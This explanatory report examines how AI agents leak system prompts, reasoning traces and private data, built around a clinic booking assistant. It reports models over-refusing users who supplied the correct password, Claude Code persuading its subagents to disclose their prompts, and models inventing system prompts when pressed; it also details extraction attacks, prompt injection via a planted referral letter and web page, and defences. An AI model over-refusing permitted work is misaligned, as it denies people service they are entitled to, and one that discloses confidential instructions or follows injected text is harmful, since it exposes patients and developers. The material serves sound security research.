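# Keeping an AI agent's internal reasoning private: how prompts, reasoning, memory and user data leak, and what protection costs in transparency

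## What does an AI agent keep out of sight, and from whom?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. When the model outputs a request for an action, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The *provider* is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A *developer* builds an application on the model, and a *user* types into that application. One company can be both provider and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

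Much of the text an agent works from never reaches the user's screen. Suppose a clinic has a booking assistant that runs on a provider's model. The assistant holds information the clinic wants to keep private: a patient's diagnosis (Ana has epilepsy), a password that lets staff override the calendar, and a pricing rule that allows 20% off a private consultation if a caller threatens to go elsewhere. Ana's brother writes to ask whether he can move her appointment.

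### One run of the booking assistant

1. The software starts with the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the provider or developer places at the beginning and normally does not show to the user. The clinic's system prompt covers opening hours and tone of voice. It also contains the pricing rule and, unwisely, the staff password.
2. The software adds the brother's message.
3. It loads *memory*, meaning information that the agent stored in one session for use in later ones. A note from the spring records Ana's epilepsy and her need for a double slot.
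4. The model writes a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text before an answer, which many authors call a chain of thought. It might note that the writer is the brother, that Ana has epilepsy and that the search should be for forty minutes.
5. The model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the software to query the calendar.
6. The software runs the query and appends the result. A careless calendar tool might return the names of the patients in the neighbouring slots as well.
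7. The model either calls another tool or writes its answer: Thursday at ten is free.
8. The developer's software, the provider or both store a log.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A Codex conversation opens with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by tool definitions and instructions from the software on the user's machine, then permission rules and a description of the local environment, and finally the user's message. Each later request repeats everything before it and adds the new material at the end, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. For the clinic, this means that Ana's diagnosis, once loaded, is sent again with every request in the conversation, even after the assistant has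 found her an appointment.

### One sequence of text with markers in it

All of this material forms the *context*, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next word. The context has no protected area for secrets, and only special tokens separate "private" text from "public" text. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a word or part of one, and a special token marks structure, such as the start of a message.

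Most providers do not publish their full message formats, but OpenAI did for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In this format, called harmony, each message starts with a marker and a header, and further markers show where the content begins and ends. The header gives the message's role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, roles earlier in this list take precedence. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message, while harmony's system message holds such things as the date and how much reasoning the model should do. Assistant messages also have a channel, which is "analysis" for the reasoning trace, "final" for the answer, and "commentary" for most tool calls.

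Given the clinic's request, a gpt-oss model would first write its remark about epilepsy in the analysis channel. It would then write a message in the commentary channel, addressed to the calendar function and containing the search terms, and end it with a marker that makes the software stop generating. The software would run the search, add the result to the sequence as a tool message and restart the model. After some more analysis, the model would offer Thursday at ten in the final channel. The model generates the remark about epilepsy and the offer of an appointment in the same way, one token at a time in a single stream.

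OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that channels "indicate the intended visibility of each message". A channel name doesn't enforce that visibility, so software outside the model has to read the markers and act on them. In the source code of kani, a library for running language models, a routine tracks the last marker and the current channel, and passes on text only if it counts as visible to the user. A setting switches the display of reasoning on or off. Developers also need a more specific rule than showing the final channel and hiding the rest, because the commentary channel sometimes carries a short plan that the model writes for the user to read.

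This sorting can fail mechanically. A thread on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, is titled *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. One participant blames the model rather than the toolkit, though he only proposes the test that would settle it. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a firmer example, in which Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text or includes internal tags in its visible output when reasoning is switched off.

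The diagnosis can leak even if the software sorts every channel perfectly. The model can read its analysis text while writing the final message, so it can repeat the diagnosis there ("since Ana has epilepsy, I looked for a longer slot"). Software that sorts by channel can't detect this, because every marker is still in the right place.

Who receives the reasoning trace depends on who runs the model. With gpt-oss, developers receive it in plain text. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call, so a service that hosts gpt-oss should return the trace to developers, who send it back with the tool's result. Once the model has given a final answer, developers should drop the old analysis messages from later requests.

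Providers withhold the trace of their own hosted models from developers too. The October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, allows developers and users to see at most a summary (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic never returns the raw text either. Developers can request a *reasoning summary*, a shortened account written by a different model, and on most newer Claude models the field is empty unless they do. The response also includes an *encrypted reasoning block*, which contains the full trace. The developer's software sends this block back with the next request so that Anthropic's server can decrypt it and put the reasoning back into the context.

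### Who may see what

| Hidden item | Who may see it | Who must not | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's diagnosis (in memory) | Ana, and the staff who treat her | Her brother, other patients, outside services that the agent calls | Privacy of the person the data describes |
| Staff password (in the system prompt) | Clinic staff, and the developer who maintains the calendar link | Every user, Ana included | Whoever has it can act as staff |
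| Pricing rule (in the system prompt) | The clinic's managers, the developer | Callers and rival clinics | Commercial value |
| Reasoning trace | The provider; with gpt-oss, the developer as well | Users | It can repeat any item above, may contain harmful text, and is useful to competitors |
| Stored log | The few people who investigate complaints and faults | Everyone else | It holds copies of everything above |

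Channels alone can't protect the diagnosis row, because Ana may read it and her brother may not, yet both are users who would read the same final channel. Channels sort text by kind rather than by reader, so something else has to establish who is typing and what that person may know. On an ordinary hosted service, the provider's machines also process all of these items in readable form, even if the clinic would prefer otherwise.

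The Model Spec makes the model itself responsible for much of this. OpenAI treats its own non-public policies, system messages, hidden reasoning, and private content supplied by the developer or user as privileged, and it wants the model to treat unlabelled material as confidential by default. It compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and answers questions from it, but does not hand it over or even mention that it exists. If someone probes for a confidential instruction, the model should refuse to reveal it and should neither confirm nor deny that it exists. OpenAI permits lying only as a last resort.

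The comparison fits the pricing rule fairly well, since the assistant can quote a price without explaining how it got there. It fits the diagnosis less well, because the assistant has to act on the epilepsy to book the right slot, and a brother who sees that his sister needs forty minutes when other patients get twenty learns something about her. Training a model to withhold information also doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI tested whether users could trick models into revealing a password from the system or developer message, or override such instructions in other ways, and its two gpt-oss models generally did worse than its o4-mini.

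### Four reasons for hiding

The items in the table need different protection because the reasons for hiding them differ. A leaked diagnosis harms someone who may not be in the conversation, and Ana's can't be replaced. The clinic can replace a leaked password within minutes, but until then a stranger can rearrange its calendar. The password is also the only item the model doesn't need to read, because the developer's software could store it and add it to calendar requests. Callers would have good reason to want to know the pricing rule. Disclosing it costs the clinic some money but might save patients money.

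With harmful content, the concern is instead how the text affects the reader. A model that reasons about a dangerous request may write out the dangerous answer before refusing. In practice, this concern comes alongside the other reasons for hiding text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the trace to users because it might contain harmful material or repeat the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, with a second model screening out harmful content.

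OpenAI first explained why it hides reasoning in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, its first model with a long hidden trace. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) argues that if the trace is faithful and readable, OpenAI can monitor it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI would not train the trace to comply with its content policies or to please users. Without that training, the trace may contain text that OpenAI does not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answer and by showing a summary of the trace.

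Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. Developers did not get the summary of that reasoning either, according to asimovaddendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. The same post traces the competitive motive for hiding reasoning to *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed the full trace of its R1 model to everyone, and users liked this.

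The monitoring argument has some support. The gpt-oss model card cites later OpenAI research in which models under direct pressure not to write "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. That would reduce *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the trace can detect what the model is doing. But the argument is about what users see, and it gives much less reason to withhold the trace from a developer who could filter it. Anyone with the gpt-oss weights can read the trace, and OpenAI asks developers to filter it before users see it. A careless developer might skip the filtering, but competitive advantage probably still explains most of the secrecy toward paying developers, and the 2025 Model Spec still lists it as a reason.

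### Reading, altering and checking

The discussion so far has been about *confidentiality*, or who can read the diagnosis, the password or the trace. *Integrity* is about who can alter them, and *auditability* is about who can check afterwards what the agent did and why.

A failure of integrity can lead to a failure of confidentiality. For example, someone could send the clinic a referral letter containing an instruction for the assistant to email out the week's bookings. If the model follows it, that is *prompt injection*, and the sender reads nothing secret until the email arrives. Developers can also alter what the model receives. The Model Spec notes that they may submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote, and a developer running gpt-oss could edit the plain-text trace before sending it back.

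Encryption alone does not protect integrity, because someone who cannot read a stored block can still copy it and send it in a different request, which is called *replay*. The defence is *binding*, which ties the block to one user, conversation, model or message history so that the provider rejects it anywhere else. Anthropic's developer notice *Preserved thinking* describes one such check. For the accounts and models it covers, the server compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those that produced the block, and returns an error if anything has changed. Even when a block is bound and unreadable, its size and the time taken to produce its reasoning can be measured. Either measurement is a *side channel* if it reveals something about the hidden text.

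Auditability tends to suffer as the other two improve. If Ana complains that her brother has found out about her epilepsy, the clinic will want to know what the model was doing when it wrote to him. With gpt-oss, the clinic can read the reasoning if the developer kept the trace. With a hosted model, it may find no readable reasoning. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* that the session logs Anthropic's coding agent saved on his computer contained a 600-character signature and no text. Anthropic holds the decryption key. Some OpenAI customers choose an arrangement under which OpenAI retains none of their data. Bolin writes that OpenAI keeps the decryption key for these customers, and the customer's side sends the encrypted reasoning back with each request. The customer therefore can't read the reasoning it holds, and OpenAI has no stored copy to decrypt.

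## How do outsiders recover a system prompt, and how much does it matter?

When a caller asks the clinic's assistant whether the clinic opens on Saturdays, the model repeats the opening hours from its system prompt. It can repeat the pricing rule in the same way, because it has to read its instructions to follow them and can copy anything it can read. Training a model to refuse makes a leak less likely, but the text stays in the prompt.

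Jawad and Brunel point out in *PSM* (2025) that a request for the system prompt is itself an instruction. Training also teaches models to do what users ask. If the clinic adds a line forbidding disclosure, the context contains two conflicting instructions, and an attacker can keep rewording the request against that fixed line until a version works.

### From plain requests to automated search

Outsiders can sometimes get a system prompt just by asking for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code to show its system prompt so that they could compare it with those of its subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a job for it. Claude Code complied. The subagents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them after the researchers told it to try harder. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

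Models that refuse a plain request for their system prompt may still comply if the user asks for a copy in another language or format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested seven models, most of them small, on system prompts whose protected contents they had withheld when asked directly. GPT-4.1-mini leaked at least part of 96% of these prompts when asked for YAML, a format programmers use for configuration files. It leaked only 9% when asked for Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Disguising the text therefore seems to matter less than making the request look like routine formatting work. The study used a loose standard, counting even a single fragment or a paraphrase as a leak.

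Persuasion over several turns relies on the model's earlier replies, which stay in the context and make the next disclosure look consistent with the last. A caller might ask the clinic's assistant whether prices are ever flexible, then in what circumstances, then by how much. Other attackers start with an unrelated task or claim to be auditors who need the information. Claude Opus 4.5 identified one appeal to compliance rules as manipulation in its reply, but Zheng and colleagues still counted a later five-turn attempt as a success.

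Their program, JustAsk, automates the choice among such techniques. It is a coding agent with a fixed, hand-written list of 14 single-message techniques and 14 multi-turn patterns, and it learns during an attack which ones suit the target. Before each attempt it scores every technique with a standard formula called the upper confidence bound:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the program has used it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques that the program has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a technique that had worked in three of five tries would score about 1.56, while one that had failed on its only try would score about 2.15, so the program would try it again.

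### Scoring an extraction without the true prompt

An attacker who has never seen the real prompt can't compare an answer against it, so JustAsk checks whether the answers agree with each other. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The consistency score is the average of the similarity between answers from repeated uses of the same technique and the similarity between answers from different techniques. A score of 0.7 or more counts as a successful extraction.

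By this standard, JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models that Zheng and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models. Only eight needed a multi-turn attack. The 100% success rate would fall to 73% with a cut-off of 0.80 and 46% with a cut-off of 0.85. Some of these models may also have had no system prompt to extract, which is a more serious problem.

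The cryptographer Matthew Green tried to infer the system prompts of GPT and Claude models from how long they reasoned. He concludes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that neither has a system prompt when called through the provider's API, the interface developers use, though both readily claimed to have one and invented plausible text when he pressed them. He may be overstating this slightly for OpenAI, since Bolin describes a server-controlled system message at the start of Codex conversations. But a short message of that kind is very different from the long rulebooks that models produce on request.

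A consistency check can't show whether a model is repeating its prompt or describing principles it learned in training, because the model will probably describe those principles in much the same way each time, whether or not a prompt contains them. Much of what JustAsk recovered looks like learned principles. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning a basic identity plus general statements about being helpful and avoiding harm, and only xAI's Grok gave them verbatim text. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and one of them, StepFun's Step3, named three different developers depending on the technique. The longest attack, 11 turns against GPT-5.2-codex, ended with the model completing what the attacker had presented as a fictional template.

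Consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94) in tests where the researchers knew the true prompt. But those tests can't show what happens when there is no prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence about hidden prompts.

### Results on assistants in real use

The evidence is better when a recovered prompt can be compared with a known copy. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the version JustAsk recovered had a similarity of 0.89 to it. JustAsk's version of the prompt for one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to a copy that others had taken from the software package Anthropic distributes.

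Zheng and colleagues also ran JustAsk on five commercial assistants. Two of these, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code that includes their prompts. Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of hand-written extraction requests, was the best of the three earlier methods in the comparison.

| Assistant | Reference prompt | JustAsk | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.872 | 0.919 |
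| Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.671 | 0.589 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | Not stated | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity Sonar | Not stated | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| Copilot CLI | Not stated | 0.669 | 0.455 |
| Average | | 0.703 | 0.606 |

For the three closed assistants, the paper reports similarity to a "ground truth" but doesn't say what that text was. The omission matters because almost all of JustAsk's lead comes from these three assistants. On the two open-source assistants, JustAsk averages 0.772 and Raccoon averages 0.754.

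Automated search seems to help with models that resist fixed requests. In a separate test with a known prompt, Raccoon scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 but 0.701 on GPT-4o, while JustAsk scored 0.752 and 0.727, respectively. But the gain over simply asking is modest. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.80, and the full search scored 0.87 after five attempts and 0.89 after ten.

### Agents that show only their actions

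A similarity of 0.7 can also overstate how much of a prompt an attack recovered. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a second measure, the share of a prompt's structural keywords that an attack recovers. These keywords are the identities, domain terms and constraints that make the prompt work. One older attack on a phone-operating agent produced text that was 74% similar to the real prompt but contained none of its keywords. Text about a similar kind of assistant will always share some meaning with the real prompt. The two groups may have calculated similarity with different embedding models, so their scores may not be exactly comparable.

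Li and colleagues tested whether extraction still works on agents that operate a phone, browser or desktop computer, where an outsider sees the agent's actions but little of its text. Their attack displays a question on a web page that the agent visits, and gets the agent to type its answer there. The attack program, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the parts that system prompts usually have. It first recovers a rough outline, then works through it part by part. After each reply, a model compares the text recovered so far with the template to identify what is missing, and the program uses that to choose its next question. The program moves on once replies stop adding new words.

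ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords from six agents, all running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It did worst on an agent whose prompt contained very long tool descriptions. The older attacks recovered almost nothing from most of the agents.

The researchers then tested a GPT-4o chatbot with an added instruction not to reveal its prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 49.9 to 14.6, while similarity fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. The instruction protected most of the specific content, but the similarity score alone would have largely hidden this. Li and colleagues hadn't designed the attack to get past a defence, so an attacker who prepared for one would probably recover more.

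### What the defences achieve

**Instructions not to reveal.** Zheng and colleagues found much smaller benefits from such instructions, but they measured only similarity. Across four models with a known prompt, average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a one-line request for confidentiality. With a 2,500-character warning that listed the attack techniques, it was 0.587, which is 18.4% lower than with no defence. This may understate the real protection, because the test prompts were built from the models' own earlier self-descriptions, so a model could score fairly well just by describing itself.

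Jawad and Brunel used a stricter test, in which another model judged whether a reply contained a paraphrase that preserved the prompt's full meaning. When they sent Raccoon's requests to GPT-5-mini, 42% succeeded without a defence and 28% after they added an instruction not to reveal the prompt. They also tried placing a fake system prompt before the real one as a decoy. This barely helped GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini leaked slightly more with the decoy.

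**Rewriting the prompt** works better. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model turn loose confidentiality statements into explicit rules that also forbid partial copies and override the user's requests. Leaks through YAML fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini.

Jawad and Brunel left the original prompt unchanged and searched for a passage to add at the end that would minimise leakage while keeping the quality of ordinary answers above a threshold, such as 90% of its original level. A model proposed five candidates at a time, a program tested each one against 50 attack requests, and the best went back to the model as examples for the next round. The final passage cut the success rate of Raccoon's requests on GPT-5-mini from 42% to 8%, and ordinary answers were about as good as before. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' claim that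 18.4% is the practical limit for defences written into a prompt. However, the attacks came from fixed lists, and nobody searched for a request that would defeat the final passage, as a program like JustAsk would.

ProxyPrompt, a more thorough form of rewriting, replaces the prompt with a numerical stand-in that has the same effect on answers to ordinary questions but is meaningless to anyone who extracts it. Finding the stand-in requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who uses a provider's API can't do it.

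**Output filters** check a reply before the user sees it. The one that Jawad and Brunel tested blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it cut the success rate of Raccoon's requests from 59% to 3%, but when the same requests asked for the answer in another language, 48% still succeeded. The filter could also block correct answers at the clinic, since a reply about opening hours could easily repeat five consecutive words of the prompt.

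**Query detection.** *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that examines the user's messages instead. It first checks each message for signs of an extraction attempt. Because attackers tend to keep rewording the same request, it also links similar messages within a session, and a small neural network classifies any cluster that grows unusually large. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught at least 91% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. At a 3.4% rate, a clinic that receives 1,000 messages a day from genuine patients would block 34 of them. Two adaptive attacks on four open models protected by AdvGuard recovered an exact copy of the prompt at most 1% of the time.

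However, the clustering stage doesn't act until a cluster contains 30 messages, and JustAsk succeeded on its first attempt with 85% of its targets. Against that kind of attacker, AdvGuard would depend almost entirely on its check of individual messages. It also doesn't cover attackers who spread their messages over several accounts, or questions that reach an agent through a web page, the method Li and colleagues used.

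### Should a system prompt be secret at all?

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists system prompt leakage among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It says that a system prompt should contain no secrets and that developers shouldn't rely on it to enforce access rules. Zheng and colleagues go further and recommend that developers treat system prompts as effectively public. The system prompts for Grok, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are already public.

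The case for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a leaked prompt which rules to get around, and competitors can copy commercial work for free. Li and colleagues tried to measure the benefit to attackers with a prompt injection that made a chatbot print a set phrase. The injection worked 13% of the time without the chatbot's prompt and 77% of the time with a copy recovered by ExtraHerO. But the researchers also changed the injection's wording between the two conditions. The reworded injection still worked 41% of the time with the output of an older attack that had recovered almost none of the prompt's keywords, so a good part of the gain probably came from the new wording. A leaked prompt may well help an attacker, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

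Following OWASP's advice, the clinic's developer can store the staff password in the software rather than in the prompt, so the clinic doesn't need to know how easily such strings leak from prompts. The evidence on that is mixed. Zheng and colleagues dropped them from their tests because they proved impractical to extract, whereas Sahu and colleagues put similar secrets in all their test prompts and recorded high leak rates, though what leaked wasn't always the secret itself.

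Access rules belong in the software too. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to discuss a booking only with someone who gives the patient's date of birth. If Ana's brother extracts this rule, he learns that he needs her date of birth, which he already knows. If the software instead sends a code to Ana's phone and checks it before releasing the booking, reading the whole prompt won't help him get the booking.

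The pricing rule is harder to move out of the prompt, because the model has to recognise when a caller is threatening to go elsewhere. The developer could keep the 20% figure in the software and release it only when the model reports such a threat. But any caller who makes the threat will get the discount and can tell others how, so the rule will stay secret only until people start comparing prices. Telling the assistant not to volunteer the rule takes little effort and will deflect casual questions, and the clinic has little reason to do more.

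A company whose product is mostly one long, carefully tested prompt has more to lose, since even a good paraphrase could help a rival imitate the product. A protective passage like Jawad and Brunel's is probably worth the effort there, but the company should still expect a patient attacker to recover much of the prompt's content.

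## Why does private data appear in a model's reasoning, and how does it reach the answer?

A system prompt leaks when someone gets the model to repeat it. Ana's diagnosis can leak more easily, because a model tends to write out private details in its reasoning while deciding whether to reveal them.

Suppose Ana's brother asks the clinic's assistant why her appointments are always so long. The system prompt forbids the assistant to write medical details in its reasoning or give them to anyone but the patient. A typical trace would read roughly: "The caller wants to know why Ana has a double slot. Her notes list epilepsy. He is her brother, so I shouldn't tell him. I'll say that the clinic sets the length of each appointment."

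The answer is fine, but the trace now contains the diagnosis next to Ana's name. The model could have reached the same decision using "a medical condition" instead of "epilepsy".

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) read 100 reasoning traces that contained private data and labelled how it got there. In about three-quarters of the leaks, the model stated the one detail the question was about, as in "The user's age is 34". In another 16.5%, it stated several details. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

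Models probably restate private data in their reasoning partly because they build each new word on the text already in their context, so stating a fact before using it usually helps. Training that rewards correct answers would reinforce this habit. Another reason is that providers mostly train models to follow instructions in their answers rather than in their reasoning. OpenAI, for example, deliberately did not train o1's reasoning trace to follow the company's content policies.

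Models also fail to follow instructions about their reasoning that have nothing to do with privacy. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes an easy test in which open models had to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." Almost all failed. The best two complied slightly more than half the time on a set of 198 science questions, and some models put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports the same problem with other instructions, such as a word limit on the reasoning.

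### The *Leaky Thoughts* experiment

Green and colleagues' main test uses 20 fictional people, each with 26 details that range from name and medication to favourite food. The model acts as a person's assistant in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and someone asks it for one of the details. Whether it should answer depends on the situation. A doctor's office may be told the person's age, for example, but a restaurant doesn't need it. The combinations make 4,160 questions.

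The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some of these models reason before answering. The researchers instructed those models to keep their thinking between two markers and to replace every private value in it with a placeholder, so that "41" would become "age".

In the check on placeholders, the eight reasoning models almost never complied. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Private values appeared in between 19% and 78% of traces, with six of the models between 49% and 55%. The two extremes, s1 and s1.1, start from the same base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so the way a model learns to reason seems to greatly affect how often private values appear in its traces.

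These percentages cover the whole test, including questions where the model was right to share the detail in its answer. In those cases, writing the value in the trace broke the instruction but revealed nothing extra to the person asking. Green and colleagues also used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the private values, and it will have made some mistakes. Neither point much affects the finding on placeholders.

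When models reasoned for longer, more of their traces contained private data, but fewer of their answers disclosed it inappropriately. The researchers controlled the length of reasoning in three models. If a model ended its reasoning early, the software replaced the closing marker with a phrase such as "But, wait", and it stopped the reasoning at the limit. When the length was raised from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces with private data rose by about 12 percentage points, and the share of answers that withheld details that were inappropriate to share rose by about 10 points.

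The models had become less likely to share anything, and two of the three also withheld more details that they should have given. The added phrases may have caused some of this, since "But, wait" can lead a model to reverse its previous conclusion. A model that reasons at length without being prompted to might behave differently.

In the clinic's case, more reasoning would make the assistant less likely to tell the brother about Ana's epilepsy but more likely to mention it in the trace. That helps only if he can't access the trace.

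### From the trace to the answer

Private data can reach the answer by accident. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, someone asks DeepSeek-R1 for a user's age to book a restaurant table. The model correctly uses a placeholder for the age in its reasoning, ends its reasoning and refuses. It then starts reasoning again in the answer, where it writes that the user is 41 and that it should use a placeholder for this, and refuses again. Software that hides everything before the marker that closes the reasoning would show this second round of reasoning to the person asking.

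On average, 5.5% of the reasoning models' answers contained some of their reasoning, with rates of 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for s1. These are rough estimates, because Green and colleagues counted answers containing phrases that usually open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay".

An attacker can use prompt injection to extract a model's reasoning trace. Researchers tested this by adding an instruction to the end of the prompt that asked the model to repeat its reasoning, and compared the results with those of a similar request for the system prompt. In 24.7% of cases, the attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the attack on the system prompt had missed. For the model s1.1, this happened in 49.5% of cases.

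In this test, though, all the private details were already in the system prompt. The trace only repeated some of them, which gave the attacker a second chance to extract them. Ana's diagnosis would likewise appear in the context twice, in the note from memory and in the trace.

Private data most often reaches the answer because the model misjudges what the situation calls for. This caused 39.8% of the leaks when Green and colleagues labelled 100 answers that contained private data, while repeated reasoning caused only 9.4%. In 15.6% the model decided that a detail was less sensitive than others, and in 10.9% it trusted whoever was asking. The clinic's assistant could make this last mistake by assuming that a brother already knows. Checking who is calling would help prevent that, but cleaning up the trace would do little.

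### Passwords and reasoning summaries

Providers that hide the trace often show a summary of it, and a summary can leak too. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this using PasswordEval, a test made up of 500 short scenarios. In each one, the system prompt contains a piece of confidential information and a password. The model should give the information only to a user who supplies the password, and should never reveal the password itself. The researchers counted exact copies of the information or the password as leaks, but not paraphrases.

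| Model | Refused correctly without the password | Gave the information with the password |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% |

The hosted models almost never revealed private data in their answers to ordinary requests. Their most common mistake was refusing users who had the right password. GPT-4o, for example, refused one user who had typed the correct password, apparently because he said he believed it was right.

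Sam and colleagues then added a fixed text to each request that presented it as fictional and denied that any access rules applied. Gemini 2.5 Flash now refused correctly only 40.4% of the time. GPT-4o still refused every user without the password, but it gave the information to only 37.8% of users with the password. This low rate is weaker evidence against GPT-4o because the authorised requests contained the same suspicious text.

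Reasoning helped little. It raised Qwen 3 14B's success rate with authorised users from 88.6% to 91.6%, but it lowered Qwen 3 8B's score on the basic task by more than seven points and made that model leak the password considerably more often.

Sam and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning summaries, which developers receive through Google's API, often contained a secret password even though the model's answers almost never did. In one scenario, the user asks for a campfire story and says he has forgotten the password. The model politely refuses in its answer, but the summary gives both the story's title and the password in a passage about how firmly the instructions forbid revealing it.

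A summary is meant to preserve what mattered in the reasoning, which in this task is the password. If the clinic's website showed such a summary, Ana's brother might read that the assistant had considered her epilepsy and decided not to mention it. OpenAI recommends screening summaries of gpt-oss traces for harmful content, which doesn't include a word like "epilepsy". A clinic has little to gain from showing callers any summary.

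For passwords, Sam and colleagues recommend having ordinary software check them, and perhaps giving the model no access to the confidential information. This is consistent with the advice to keep the staff password out of the system prompt. The recommendation is harder to apply to a diagnosis that the assistant needs for its work.

### Have later models improved?

Later tests differ from *Leaky Thoughts*, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PasswordEval on six small models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families, with an instruction that also banned passwords and confidential information from the trace. They scored privacy from 0 to 100, where 100 means no leaks. Before any extra training, Qwen 3 14B scored 99.9 for its answers and 11.8 for its traces. Four of the other models also scored below 30 for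 their traces. The sixth, Phi 4 14B, scored 74.6 on PasswordEval but only 0.4 on a second test, which used real conversations between people and chatbots.

Hosted models are harder to test because their traces are hidden. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Safer Reasoning Traces* by asking six models, including Claude Opus and o3, to write their steps in the visible reply. They gave each model a personal detail, such as an email address or a social security number, and then asked for it. On average, the models repeated the detail in 52.3% of runs when asked a plain question and 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The rate rose from 46% to 85% for Claude Opus and from 17% to 64% for o3.

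This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The steps are text that the models wrote for the user, so they may not resemble the hidden trace. The two questions also differed in more than the request for steps. The plain one asked for any details relevant to a study, while the other asked for the value itself and told the model to recall the earlier conversation. The detail also came from the person asking, so it isn't obvious that the model should have withheld it. The results do show that models protect some details more than others. When reasoning step by step, they gave out names, job details and similar information 98% of the time, but card and social security numbers 55% of the time.

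### Anonymising the trace after the model has written it

The simplest remedy is to let the model write private values in its reasoning and then remove them. Green and colleagues tried this with a procedure called RANA ("reason, anonymise, answer"). The software stops the model at the end of its reasoning, a second model replaces each private value with a placeholder, and the first model writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

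Across eight models, this improved the privacy of answers by an average of 3.1 percentage points. It also reduced utility, the share of appropriate details that the model provided, by 8.1 points. R1-Llama-70B's utility fell from 85% to 70%, while its privacy improved by only three points.

Three models gained no privacy, and an extra experiment suggests why for two of them, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment kept "Female", for example, in the user's profile but changed it to "Woman" throughout the trace. Both models mostly used the profile's wording in their answers, so they were taking the value from the prompt and making little use of the edited trace.

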